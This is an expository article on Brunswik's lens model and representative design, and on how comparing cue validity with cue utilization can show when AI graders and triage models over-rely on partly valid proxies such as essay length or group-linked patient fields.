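# Representative design for AI evaluations when proxy cues are only partly valid

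## What are proxy cues and representative design?

A proxy cue is an observable feature that predicts, imperfectly, something a judge cannot observe directly. Teachers, doctors and magistrates rely on such cues, and so do the AI models that grade essays and compare answers. In representative design, the tester draws the cases for a test of judgement from the situations in which the judge will work, so that each cue is about as common and as trustworthy in the test as in those situations. The psychologist Egon Brunswik (1903–1955) proposed the method, basing it on his account of how people infer what they cannot see from evidence that sometimes misleads them.

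### Essay length as a proxy

The length of a school essay is a familiar proxy for its quality. Pupils who have more to say and more skill in developing it tend to write more, so a teacher who knew only the word count could guess the grade better than chance. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, examined 1,000 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.73, where 1 would mean that longer essays always scored higher and 0 would mean that they tended to score neither higher nor lower. The shortest fifth of the essays (234 words or fewer) averaged 1.88, and the longest fifth (478 words or more) averaged 4.07. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found a similar correlation of 0.71 in the same public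 collection of essays.

A rule that uses only essay length can therefore do surprisingly well. Rangel and Davalos used 100 graded essays to set word-count cutoffs between grades, then applied the rule to the rest. They measured agreement with the human raters by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The length rule reached 0.688, compared with about 0.745 between two human raters. The best of eighteen open-weight language models (which anyone can download and run) reached 0.604 when given the essays and the scoring rubric. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, Son and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a length-only rule beat every configuration of the much smaller models they tried.

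The same rule fails on a short essay that argues well and on a long one that repeats itself. These are conflict cases, in which the proxy indicates the wrong answer. A proxy can also fail for a whole group of cases. When Rangel and Davalos fitted the length rule on six essay topics and applied it to a seventh, agreement averaged 0.67, but it dropped to 0.49 on the topic of car-free cities, where pupils wrote the longest essays. A word count that indicated an unusually full essay on other topics was ordinary on this one.

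Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found a sharper version of this reversal in answers that AI models wrote to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher (typical rank correlations were between 0.60 and 0.74), because answers that covered more of the required points were both longer and better. But length predicted almost nothing between the two families of models, which had different writing styles. One averaged about 230 characters an answer and the other about 520, yet their average marks were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868 of full marks). The graders were also language models, and no human marker checked their work, so the result concerns marks under a rubric, not quality as a teacher would see it.

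The colour of the pen has no predictive value, so a grader who lets it sway the mark can only lose accuracy, and "ignore it" is the right advice. That advice is often wrong for length, because ignoring a partly valid proxy throws information away. Rangel and Davalos describe a 610-word essay that each of their three best models scored 3. A rule that combined the models' scores with length raised the mark to 4, closer to the human score of 5. Across all the held-out test essays, the three models' average score, after calibration on 100 graded essays, agreed with the raters at 0.621, and adding length raised this to 0.758.

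Rangel and Davalos measure this gain against human scores, and they caution that human raters may reward length more than the rubric warrants. Part of the gain may therefore come from copying the raters' habit, and they advise against using length to score essays when the decision has consequences for the pupil. Even an accurate grading rule can reward padding if it gives credit for length. Whether a grader relies too much on length therefore depends on what counts as the correct score, which essays the grader will meet and what else it can see in them.

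### Judging from fallible cues

Brunswik came to the general problem through perception. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, yet people judge the sizes of things around them very well. They must be using other evidence about distance, all of it fallible. *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956) reports a student's preliminary attempt to measure how fallible, using twelve photographs from a popular magazine. An object's height in the picture correlated at about 0.6 with its real distance, the number of items between two objects at about 0.4 with the difference in their distances, and brightness at about 0.2 with distance. The sample was small and Brunswik expected the figures to change, but they illustrate his claim that no single cue is sufficient and that a perceiver succeeds by using several overlapping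 cues.

Brunswik called this view probabilistic functionalism. It is probabilistic because cues only make a state of the world more or less likely, and functional because it studies how well an organism copes with its surroundings. He pictured the process as a lens. Rays spread out from a hidden state of the world into many visible cues, and the judge brings them back together in one judgement. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the original lens image to his colleague Fritz Heider; Brunswik added experiment and measurement.

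In a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond, which Kaufmann and colleagues use as their example, ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' answers to the Rorschach inkblot test. The criterion is the true state or outcome that a correct judgement would match, here the patient's score on a standard IQ test. (Brunswik called it the "distal variable".) A cue is an observable feature from which a judge can infer the criterion, here each of the four Rorschach features. Cue validity is how strongly a cue predicts the criterion in a stated population, and cue utilization is how strongly the judge's answers vary with the cue. Achievement is the correlation between judgements and criterion over a set of cases. For the median psychologist in Hammond's study, it was 0.47.

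The distinction between validity and utilization matters most for proxies. A researcher can measure a cue's validity without any judge present, because it depends only on the world, while utilization is how much a judge relies on the cue. Brunswik expected a well-adapted perceiver to rely most on the most valid cues, but he saw no guarantee of it. He wrote that utilization may be slight or absent where validity is considerable, and that it may also exceed validity, as he thought it probably did in many social stereotypes. A later formula, the lens model equation, uses the same distinction to divide achievement into parts.

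People can also substitute one cue for another, which Brunswik called vicarious functioning. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) gives the example of a judge who must predict whether a defendant will abscond if released on bail. Strong ties to the community may be a good cue. If the file doesn't mention them, the judge may use the defendant's age instead, believing that age and community ties go together. This flexibility lets people judge fairly well from incomplete information, but it also makes it hard for an observer to tell which cue they used. For example, a grader who gives longer essays higher marks may be responding to length or to the fuller arguments that longer essays tend to contain.

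### Two meanings of "ecological validity"

Brunswik called cue validity "ecological validity", but that phrase now usually means something else. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) defines it as the degree to which a research context is indicative of real-world environments or generalises to them. This is a property of a study, whereas Brunswik meant a property of a cue. A realistic study may therefore contain many cues that predict very little, and a cue may predict strongly in a population that no realistic study has examined.

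Brunswik's followers have resented the change. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, calls it a corruption that confuses the predictive value of a cue with the representativeness of an experiment. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, also object to the modern usage because researchers apply the phrase to stimuli, tasks, settings, methods and results, seldom define it, and often use it to dismiss experiments they dislike. Others are less critical. According to the OECS entry, ideas evolve and a shift in meaning is not in itself a fault. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, defends both uses and links them, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment.

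Distinguishing the two ideas matters more than settling which one should be called "cue validity." From here on, "cue validity" means the predictive value of a cue, and realism is called "realism."

### Systematic and representative design

If people adapt to the cues in their surroundings, including how those cues occur together, as Brunswik's theory holds, then an experiment that rearranges the cues may measure how people cope with the rearrangement. Most experiments of his day did rearrange them, through systematic design. In this approach, the experimenter picks one or a few variables, changes them in regular steps, and holds the others constant or separates them from the chosen ones. Systematic design is attractive because it makes causes clear. If only one variable changed, that variable produced the difference in the response.

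Brunswik complained that this procedure artificially "ties" some variables and "unties" others. His example of tying was a classic task in which people compare the lengths of two lines at the same distance from the eye. The physically longer line always casts the longer image on the retina, so the results cannot show which of the two lengths people are responding to. Factorial experiments untie variables by design, because they combine every level of one variable with every level of the others. In one study of rats pulling strings, the experimenters crossed three levels of each of five variables, such as the length of the string and the time since the last feeding. They used one rat for each of the 243 combinations, which removed any correlation among the five variables. Dhami and colleagues note that a full crossing can also produce combinations that could not exist outside the laboratory.

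Both faults are easy to reproduce with essays. Suppose a tester collects excellent long essays and poor short ones. A grader who only counts words will look like an expert, because length matches quality in this set. Suppose instead that the tester pads half of the good essays and half of the bad ones with empty sentences, so that length no longer tracks quality. If the padded essays get higher marks, the tester has shown that length influences the grader. But length has no validity in this set, so any use of it counts as error, while the same use might make the grader's marks more accurate in an ordinary classroom. The tester can therefore learn from the padded set that a grader uses the proxy, but not whether the grader uses it too much for the essays that pupils actually write.

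Brunswik made much the same distinction. He accepted that a systematic experiment can prove that an effect is possible, at least under certain conditions, or rule out a trivial explanation, and that this is often enough. He thought such experiments were weakest at estimating the relative weights of competing factors, because those weights depend on how widely the experimenter varied each factor and how often each value occurred.

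Representative design leaves the cues as they are. The tester first names a reference class, the population of situations to which the result should apply, and then assembles cases that keep its cue values, correlations and validities, preferably by random sampling. The tester then separates the cues' influences statistically during the analysis, rather than through experimental controls. In Brunswik's own demonstration, an assistant interrupted a student at intervals in her daily life, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. Across 93 situations, her estimates correlated almost perfectly with the true sizes. The data did not support a well-known laboratory illusion, in which people overestimate vertical lines relative to horizontal ones, but this is weak evidence against it because the study had one main observer and only 25 vertical extents.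 Weber's law, the laboratory finding that the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to the size of the thing judged, did carry over to these everyday situations.

Brunswik accused psychologists of a double standard because they sampled people carefully but did not sample situations. An early study of whether people can judge intelligence from photographs used 63 judges and only 12 faces. Adding judges could make the average opinion of those 12 faces more precise, but it could not show how people would judge other faces. Hammond states the rule that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. An experimenter who ignores this rule cannot know whether the chosen case is typical.

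Experimental psychologists mostly resisted representative design. Hammond reports two objections. The first is that researchers can't sample situations, or can't do so easily. The second is that they don't need to, because experiments are meant to test hypotheses, not to describe life outside the laboratory. Hammond thought recordings and simulations were weakening the first objection, but admitted that debate over the second had reached an impasse. The second objection has less force when a test is meant to predict performance in use. In a passage that the Brunswik Society (2022) reproduces, Brunswik argues that a representative sample allows an estimate of the overall success rate because it includes both the occasional serious failures that fallible cues cause and the many cases in which the same cues work well.

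Tests of AI models raise the same problem. A model that grades essays also relies on cues, some of which are proxies, and its developers often evaluate it on curated tests, with cases chosen for difficulty, clarity, coverage or convenience instead of sampled from a reference class. This raises the questions of whether comparing cue validity with cue utilization can show when a model relies too much on a partly valid proxy, and whether representative sampling exposes reliance that curated tests hide.

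## How does the lens model separate what a cue predicts from how it is used?

Researchers who use the lens model fit two regressions to the same cues, one to predict the criterion and one to predict the judgement. A regression finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to a quantity across many cases. For example, a researcher might record each essay's word count, number of reasons and number of spelling errors, and find the weights that best predict its quality. The researcher would then find the weights that best predict the marks a particular grader gave the same essays.

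Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write the pair as follows for k cues, X_1 to X_k:

Y_e = β_e1 X_1 + … + β_ek X_k + ε_e

Y_s = β_s1 X_1 + … + β_sk X_k + ε_s

Y_e is the criterion and Y_s is the judgement. Each β is the weight on a cue, and each ε is an error, the part the weighted sum misses. The weights in the upper equation describe the essays, and those in the lower equation describe the grader. Because both sets of weights refer to the same cues in the same cases, the researcher can compare them cue by cue.

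Many studies fit only the judge's regression, a practice called policy capturing. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace it to a 1954 study by Herring, one of Hammond's students. Herring asked clinicians to judge from patients' psychological test results how they would respond to surgical anaesthesia. No objective measure of the outcome existed, so Herring could compare a medic's weights with a psychologist's but could not check either against actual outcomes. A study of an AI grader has the same limit if it reports only that marks rise steeply with length.

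### The lens model equation

In 1964 three papers in the journal *Psychological Review* linked the two regressions to achievement. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published the original formula, Hammond, Hursch and Todd applied the approach to clinical judgement, and Ledyard Tucker proposed the simpler version that became standard:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is achievement.
- R_e is the predictability of the criterion: its correlation with the best weighted sum of the cues.
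- R_s is the consistency of the judge: the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- G is matching, the correlation between those two weighted sums. It equals 1 when the judge's weights are proportional to the environment's.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) describes the equation as a mathematical identity, which means that it holds for any set of cases to which both regressions have been fitted. When the criterion and the judgements are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is the average of their product. Each is the sum of a predicted part and an error, so the product has four pieces. The two pieces that pair a predicted part with an error average zero, because the errors in a least-squares regression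 are uncorrelated with the cues. The predicted parts have standard deviations of R_e and R_s and correlate at G, so they contribute G R_e R_s. The errors have standard deviations of √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²) and correlate at C, so they contribute the remaining term, C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²).

Predictability limits what a judge can achieve by adding up the cues. Hammond's clinical psychologists had a median achievement of 0.47, which was close to this limit. Dhami and Mumpower report that the best weighted sum of the four Rorschach features correlated with IQ at only 0.479. The limit applies only to the cues in the regression. When the clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test, their median achievement rose to 0.64. The clinicians also differed in how they used the cues, which the median doesn't show. Some relied on cues with no validity, while others neglected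 valid ones.

Consistency, R_s, measures how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces a set of judgements. A person who gives the same essay a 3 on Monday and a 5 on Friday will have a low R_s. A program that always gives the same essay the same mark may also have a low R_s, because the value falls below 1 if the program uses a cue that the researcher left out or combines the cues in a way that no weighted sum can copy. Weighted sums did well in Hammond's study. He fitted one to each clinician's judgements of 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's judgements of 39 others, with a median correlation of 0.85.

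C measures what the judge's marks and the criterion share beyond the weighted sums. Suppose a rich vocabulary makes essays better and a grader rewards it, but the researcher did not record vocabulary. Quality and marks will then tend to exceed their predicted values on the same essays, and C will be positive. C will also be positive if quality and marks both rise with length up to some point and then level off, because a straight-line weight misses the bend in both.

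A regression model that fits a judge's judgments well does not show that the judge adds up cues mentally. In 1964 Hammond and his co-authors wrote that clinicians' inferences were nearly identical to multiple regression, but by 1996 he thought he had overemphasised the technique, because nothing in the lens model requires it. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, claim only that people often judge as if they were using a weighted sum, which is compatible with many mental processes. The weights also call for caution, because when cues do not simply add together, the importance of any one of them may be hard or impossible to assess, as Kaufmann and colleagues note in *Brunswik's Lens Model*.

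### Simple and partial validity

A cue can predict well by itself and add almost nothing to the other cues. Imagine a population of essays in which a grader can see two things, substance (how well the essay argues its case) and length. Both are on standardised scales, and they correlate at 0.5. Quality, which is also on a standardised scale, depends on them in this way:

quality = 0.6 × substance + 0.1 × length + noise

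The noise is everything about quality that the two cues miss. In this population, length correlates with quality at 0.40, which is its simple validity. Length contributes only 0.1 of this directly. That weight is its partial validity, the difference that length makes between essays of equal substance. The other 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) arises because longer essays tend to have more substance, and substance predicts quality.

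A researcher can calculate the weight on length from the correlations alone. Substance correlates with quality at 0.65, so the weight is (0.40 − 0.5 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.1. Length alone accounts for 16% of the variation in quality (0.40²), substance alone for 42.25%, and the two together for 43%. Once an essay's substance is known, its length therefore accounts for less than one additional percentage point of the variation in quality.

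Partial validity depends on which other cues are available. A grader who could not assess substance at all should give length a weight of 0.40, since length would then have to stand in for substance as well. This is one reason adding length improved the scores of the language models that Rangel and Davalos studied. The models' own scores had not captured everything that length predicted about the human marks.

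### Two graders who use length differently

Suppose two graders mark these essays. Grader A weights substance at 0.75 and length at 0.125, while Grader B weights them at 0.2 and 0.7. Each grader's marks also contain random noise unrelated to the noise in quality, so C is zero. The marks are standardised too. The table gives exact population values, which a real study could only estimate.

| | Quality | Grader A | Grader B |
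|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on substance | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Weight on length | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with length | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Multiple correlation with both cues (R_e or R_s) | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Matching, G | | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Achievement, r_a | | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Correlation with length, divided by R_e or R_s | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Weight on length, divided by R_e or R_s | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

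The graders are equally consistent and face the same essays, so matching accounts for the whole difference in their achievement. Each of grader A's weights is 1.25 times the corresponding weight for quality, so A's matching is 1.00 and A's achievement is 1.00 × 0.66 × 0.82 = 0.54. Grader B's matching is 0.76, which gives an achievement of 0.76 × 0.66 × 0.82 = 0.41, barely better than the 0.40 from ranking the essays by length.

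Comparing utilization with validity would wrongly suggest that A relies too much on length. A's marks correlate with length at 0.50, while quality correlates with it at only 0.40, yet A weights the two cues in exactly the right proportion. The gap arises because the two cues account for 67% of the variation in A's marks but only 43% of the variation in quality, so each cue correlates more strongly with the marks than with quality. Even the best possible grader, who used the ideal weights with no noise, would show this gap. That grader's marks would correlate with length at 0.61 and with quality at 0.66, the highest achievement that these cues allow.

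Dividing each correlation by R_e or R_s removes the effect of unequal noise and gives the correlation between length and the predictable part of quality or of the marks. This is 0.61 for both quality and A, so the false alarm disappears, and 0.98 for B. Dividing the weights in the same way separates the graders more sharply (0.15 for quality and A, 0.86 for B), because the weights exclude the part of the correlation that comes from length's association with substance.

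Noise can also hide overreliance on a cue. If B marked so erratically that R_s fell to 0.41, while the weights kept their proportions, B's marks would correlate with length at 0.40. Utilization would then equal validity, although B would still be marking mostly by length. A researcher who wants to compare the sizes of utilization and validity therefore also needs both multiple correlations.

Achievement is an even weaker guide to reliance on a proxy. Another grader who was as consistent as A and B but gave length as much weight as substance would have a G of 0.92 and an achievement of 0.50, only 0.04 below A's. Relative to substance, this grader gives length six times the weight it should have, but the two cues are correlated enough that the error seldom changes the order of the essays. Hogarth and Karelaia show that this pattern is general. They compared five ways of using three cues to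 choose the better of two options, including precise weights, equal weights and reliance on a single cue. They found that correlation among the cues and noise in the criterion both narrow the differences in accuracy. The methods disagreed in only 8 to 30% of the cases examined.

An unrecorded cue can hide the difference. If B also used a predictive cue that the researcher had not measured, and this raised C to 0.3, B's achievement would rise from 0.41 to 0.54. B would then look as accurate as A while still weighting length as heavily as before.

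### What the equation shows about human judges

Psychologists have applied the equation to human judges since the 1960s. A working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth combines results from 78 papers, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgements. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers and reaches the same broad conclusions. The averages here come from the working paper. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann's *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) covers 49 tasks from 31 studies and excludes any in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task. They argued that professionals such as doctors and managers rarely get such help.

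| Average | 259 environments (2007) | The 67 of these without learning trials | 49 tasks without feedback (2013) | The same 49, corrected for measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, r_a | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching, G | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Predictability, R_e | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

C averaged only 0.05 in the 259 environments, so most of what people achieved in these studies came from weighted sums of the recorded cues. Kaufmann and colleagues left C out of their 2013 analysis because earlier work had found it to be small. The median G was 0.91, higher than the average, so people weighted the cues roughly as they should in most environments and poorly in a minority. The high median is weaker evidence against excessive reliance on proxies than it seems, because the grader who weighted length and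 substance equally also had a G above 0.9, and G does not identify which cue a judge has misweighted.

R_e and R_s were almost the same on average but almost unrelated across the environments (the correlation was 0.08). They could therefore differ widely in a single study, so the similar averages don't justify ignoring unequal noise. People matched the weights about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones, and achievement varied mainly with G (a correlation of 0.77).

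Matching was worse in tasks that resemble essay grading. G averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. It was 0.89 when the cues were uncorrelated and 0.76 when they overlapped heavily. Overlap was still associated with poorer matching after Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the number of cues. They suggest that the method may be partly responsible, because a regression gives each judge one fixed set of weights and so cannot represent someone who switches between overlapping cues from case to case. Laboratory studies provide little evidence about overlap, since 62% of those that could be classified used uncorrelated cues, compared with none of the field studies.

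G also varied with the relative importance of the cues, averaging 0.91 where all the cues deserved equal weight and 0.80 where each cue deserved more weight than all the weaker ones combined, as substance does in the example. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people approach tasks with simple expectations, which work best when cues deserve equal weight. If so, a judge will tend to give a weak proxy too much weight when it appears beside a much stronger cue. The averages are consistent with this explanation but cannot test it, because they do not include weights for individual cues.

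Inconsistency lowered accuracy. Judges' actual achievement averaged 0.55, but it would have averaged 0.64 (the product G R_e) if they had applied their own weights without any noise. Replacing people with weighted sums of their own cues, called bootstrapping, would therefore usually have improved accuracy, although only a test on new cases can confirm this. Kaufmann and Wittmann also found an overall advantage for bootstrapping in 35 studies without feedback, and it was larger when the criterion was objective than when it was a test score or another person's opinion. However, bootstrapping does not correct misplaced weights. It would raise grader B's achievement from 0.41 to 0.50, still below that of the noisy grader A, and B would rely on length as heavily as before.

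The corrections for measurement error in the 2013 analysis should be interpreted with care. Human judgements and many criteria are unreliable, which lowers correlations, so Kaufmann and colleagues estimated what the averages would be without this unreliability. For fields where they had no figures on judges' reliability, they assumed 0.90. The corrected G is the hardest to interpret. Random error in the criterion lowers R_e, but in a large sample it doesn't change the relative sizes of the weights, so G stays the same. It lowers G only by making the estimated weights less precise. The analysis also reports that bootstrapping would improve achievement by 0.23 after correction, up from 0.07. The 0.23 is the difference between a corrected value for the models (0.62) and an uncorrected one for the judges (0.39). With the judges' corrected value (0.45), the gain is 0.17.

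The later analysis also compares fields. Before correction for measurement error, achievement was lowest in psychology (0.22), where many tasks involved predicting violence, and highest in business (0.50). Experts did no better than students overall (0.37 and 0.40). In education, experts had a higher G than students (0.89 compared with 0.68), but the experts' figure comes from 20 teachers who predicted two reading scores for the same kindergarten children, while the students judged other things.

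Karelaia and Hogarth used learning studies to compare three kinds of feedback that might help people weight cues better. Judges were told whether each judgement was right, what weights they had been using, or how the cues related to the criterion. After adjusting for the judges' starting level and the features of the task, only feedback about how the cues related to the criterion was associated with a larger improvement in G R_s, the part of achievement that depends on the judge. The extra gain in G R_s was about 0.1, but there was no reliable extra gain in achievement. They found no evidence that judges improved by learning their own weights.

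## How much should a model rely on a partly valid cue?

Many tests of AI models change one feature of a case and record whether the answer changes. Suppose a model must choose which of two hospital patients to treat first, and it switches its choice when the tester changes only one patient's neighbourhood. The switch shows that the model is sensitive to neighbourhood, but that isn't necessarily a mistake, because where people live can help predict how ill they are.

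A model that changes its answer when the neighbourhood changes may be relying on the neighbourhood more than the evidence warrants (excess), less than it warrants (shortfall), or by the right amount. Even a model that relies on it too little can switch its answer in a few close cases. To tell these possibilities apart, a tester needs a reference standard, an explicit statement of how much reliance on the cue the evidence supports. A test that counts every changed answer as bias also has a standard, usually unstated, that the right amount of reliance is zero. That standard is correct for an irrelevant cue, such as the colour of a pen, but not for a partly valid one.

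### Two reference standards

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, compare models with two standards, one of which is the rule that generated the outcomes. In a simulation, the researchers write this rule themselves, so they can calculate exactly how someone who knew it would respond to a change in any cue. Outside simulations, researchers can only estimate the rule, as in the upper regression of the lens model.

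A model that has seen a few dozen cases cannot know the rule either. The other standard is therefore a statistical learner that receives the same examples as the model. Wu and Xiao use a Bayesian linear regression, which starts with an expectation about the weights and revises it in light of the examples. It assumes that each patient's risk score is a weighted sum of the fields plus random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, and it initially expects each weight to lie around zero, with a standard deviation τ of 1. Its best estimate of the weights is then

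θ̂ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ XᵀY

where X holds the field values, Y holds the risk scores and I is the identity matrix. Without the term in σ²/τ² this would be ordinary regression. The term pulls the weights slightly towards zero, and it matters less as the examples accumulate. Because the learner estimates all the weights together, it responds to each cue's partial validity, not its simple validity.

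The two standards can disagree, since a useless field may happen to go with high risk in a small sample. Wu and Xiao describe their learner as one of several possible benchmarks. It has an advantage over a language model because its design already specifies that the rule is a weighted sum and how noisy the scores are. A gap between the learner and the language model shows that the examples contained information the model did not use, but not that a careful human reader would have used it.

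### How the audit works

The simulation places each imaginary patient in one of two hidden groups, which represent a protected attribute such as race and never appear in the prompt. Task fields, such as "creatinine marker", always contribute to a patient's true risk and do not depend on the group. Proxy fields, such as "inflammation composite", run higher in one group, and the researchers set how much they add to risk. Wu and Xiao use "proxy" in the legal sense, for a field that tracks a protected attribute, but their proxies are also proxy cues in the sense used here whenever they help to predict risk. Most comparisons use eight task fields and four proxy fields.

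The model must choose one patient from each of 99 pairs, which range from near ties to clear differences in risk. The target is the patient with the higher true risk. The researchers make two versions of each pair, giving the target the proxy values the same patient would have had as a member of group 1 in one version and of group 0 in the other. They leave the target's task fields and the other patient unchanged. They present each version twice, with the target described first and then second, because some models choose one position more often.

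The proxy-specific effect (PSE) measures how much the replacement changes the choices:

PSE = (1/n) Σ_p [ (Z_p10 + Z_p11)/2 − (Z_p00 + Z_p01)/2 ]

Z is 1 if the model picks the target and 0 if it picks the other patient. Its subscripts give the pair p, the group whose proxy values the target has, and the order of presentation. If a model picks the target in both orders with group 1's values but in only one order with group 0's, the pair's difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Reliance, in percentage points, is 100 times the average difference over all n pairs.

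Both reference standards go through the same replacements, so each has its own PSE. Wu and Xiao subtract the standard's PSE from the model's and report an excess if the 95% interval for the difference lies above zero, a shortfall if it lies below zero, and no resolved difference if it includes zero.

### Reliance that does not follow the evidence

Wu and Xiao tested four models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3.7-max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without examples, proxies that predicted nothing shifted all four models' answers by 20 to 23 points. This result is hard to interpret because the prompt included a statement that higher values meant greater severity. In a stricter version, Wu and Xiao removed that statement and gave the models eighty example patients with their risk scores. They then raised the proxies' contribution in four steps, from nothing to about a third of the variation in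 true risk. The table shows reliance in percentage points.

| Contribution of the proxies | True rule | Learner | Sonnet | DeepSeek | Qwen | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 29 |
| Weak | 6 | 4 | 21 | 22 | 28 | 32 |
| Medium | 17 | 13 | 26 | 25 | 28 | 32 |
| Strong | 27 | 23 | 24 | 21 | 30 | 32 |

All four models relied heavily on useless proxies, and their reliance hardly changed as the proxies became useful. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when no reliance was warranted, and 21 points when the learner's was 23. A test that recorded only the size of the effect would not distinguish these two results, even though the reliance was entirely excessive in the first case and about right in the second.

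Wu and Xiao summarise the pattern with a tracking slope, the number of points a model's reliance rises for each point the learner's rises. A slope of 1 would mean full adjustment. The pooled slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, with one-sided 95% bounds of −0.04 and 0.13. GPT's answers vary from run to run, and two further runs gave it a slope of 0.28 (interval 0.05 to 0.53), still far from 1. DeepSeek and Qwen showed the same excess and similarly flat slopes in two newly generated populations.

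The field names also affected reliance. When the same numbers had social names such as "community health index" and there were no examples, Sonnet's reliance fell to about zero. This was close to correct when the proxies predicted nothing, but 10 to 12 points too low when they predicted risk. The names may have prompted caution about group-linked information, but part of the effect comes from their ordinary meaning, since a high community health index suggests less need for treatment.

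Wu and Xiao ran a further experiment to separate simple from partial validity. They adjusted the eighty examples so that each useless proxy correlated with the risk scores at exactly 0 or at 0.4. With the neutral names, Sonnet's reliance rose from 22 to 34 points, while the learner's rose only from −1 to 1, because the proxies still added little once the task fields were known. Simple correlations could explain Sonnet's rise here, but they don't explain the main experiment, where its reliance barely moved although the average correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.49.

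### Ordered labels and hospital records

Part of the excess came from how the prompt displayed the proxies. Wu and Xiao divided each useless proxy into four bands, labeled either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both displays carry the same information about which patients share a band, and the learner's reliance was −5 points with either.

| Model | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
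|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

The models probably treat a higher level as a sign of greater need. Levels tend to be higher in group 1, so this favours patients from that group even though the models have no information about the groups. Income bands and area deprivation scores could have the same effect in real files. But the order of the levels doesn't explain the whole effect, because Qwen's reliance on the arbitrary codes was still about 10 points.

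Wu and Xiao also ran a test on real records of diabetic patients from American hospitals, using only Sonnet. They fitted a rule that predicts readmission within thirty days from nine clinical fields, and asked Sonnet to choose which of two discharged patients to call first. The rule did not use the patient's insurer or source of admission. Replacing both with values drawn from the other racial group's distribution changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points (interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 1.3 for the learner.

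This does not show that Sonnet ignores insurance, because the replacement changed either category for only 379 of the 1,200 targets and seldom moved anyone into or out of the group of patients who were on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) or paid for their own care. In a separate check, the researchers made membership of that group predictive and switched every target from a private insurer to Medicaid. This switch moved the true rule's choices by 10.4 points and Sonnet's by 40.3.

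### Accuracy and reliance

Accuracy was a poor guide to reliance. Sonnet misranked 27.3% of the pairs in one condition and 25.8% in another, but its reliance on useless proxies was +10 points in the first and −8 in the second. In a third condition, the four models' accuracy differed by about 2 points and their reliance by almost 17. Across Sonnet's conditions, the correlation between reliance and ranking error beyond the learner's was 0.26 after adjusting for the number of fields, and the interval included zero (−0.12 to 0.56). These results fit the lens model, in which two graders can be similarly accurate while giving length very different weights.

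Accuracy can also improve even if a model's choices stay the same. Qwen's accuracy rose by 15 points as the proxies grew stronger, but it would have risen by 12 points even if Qwen had kept its original choices, because the true ranking had moved closer to them.

### What limits the audit

The models may give the proxies too much weight as part of a broader failure to learn from the examples. With twelve fields and useless proxies, the four models misranked 30 to 38% of the pairs after seeing eighty examples, while the learner misranked 2%. A model that has not learned which fields matter may treat every high number as bad. GPT's results fit this explanation, since with only six fields it misranked 9% of the pairs and its reliance on the proxies was 7 points. In a small check with Sonnet, reliance on the proxies disappeared when Wu and Xiao stated the rule and its weights in the prompt.

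DeepSeek's figures need particular care because it often chose a different patient when the order of presentation changed. Its reliance on useless proxies fell from 24 points to about 3 when the analysis was restricted to pairs on which it chose consistently. Wu and Xiao point out that this restriction changes the set of pairs as well as removing noise. Even so, much of DeepSeek's measured excess reliance comes from choices that also depended on presentation order.

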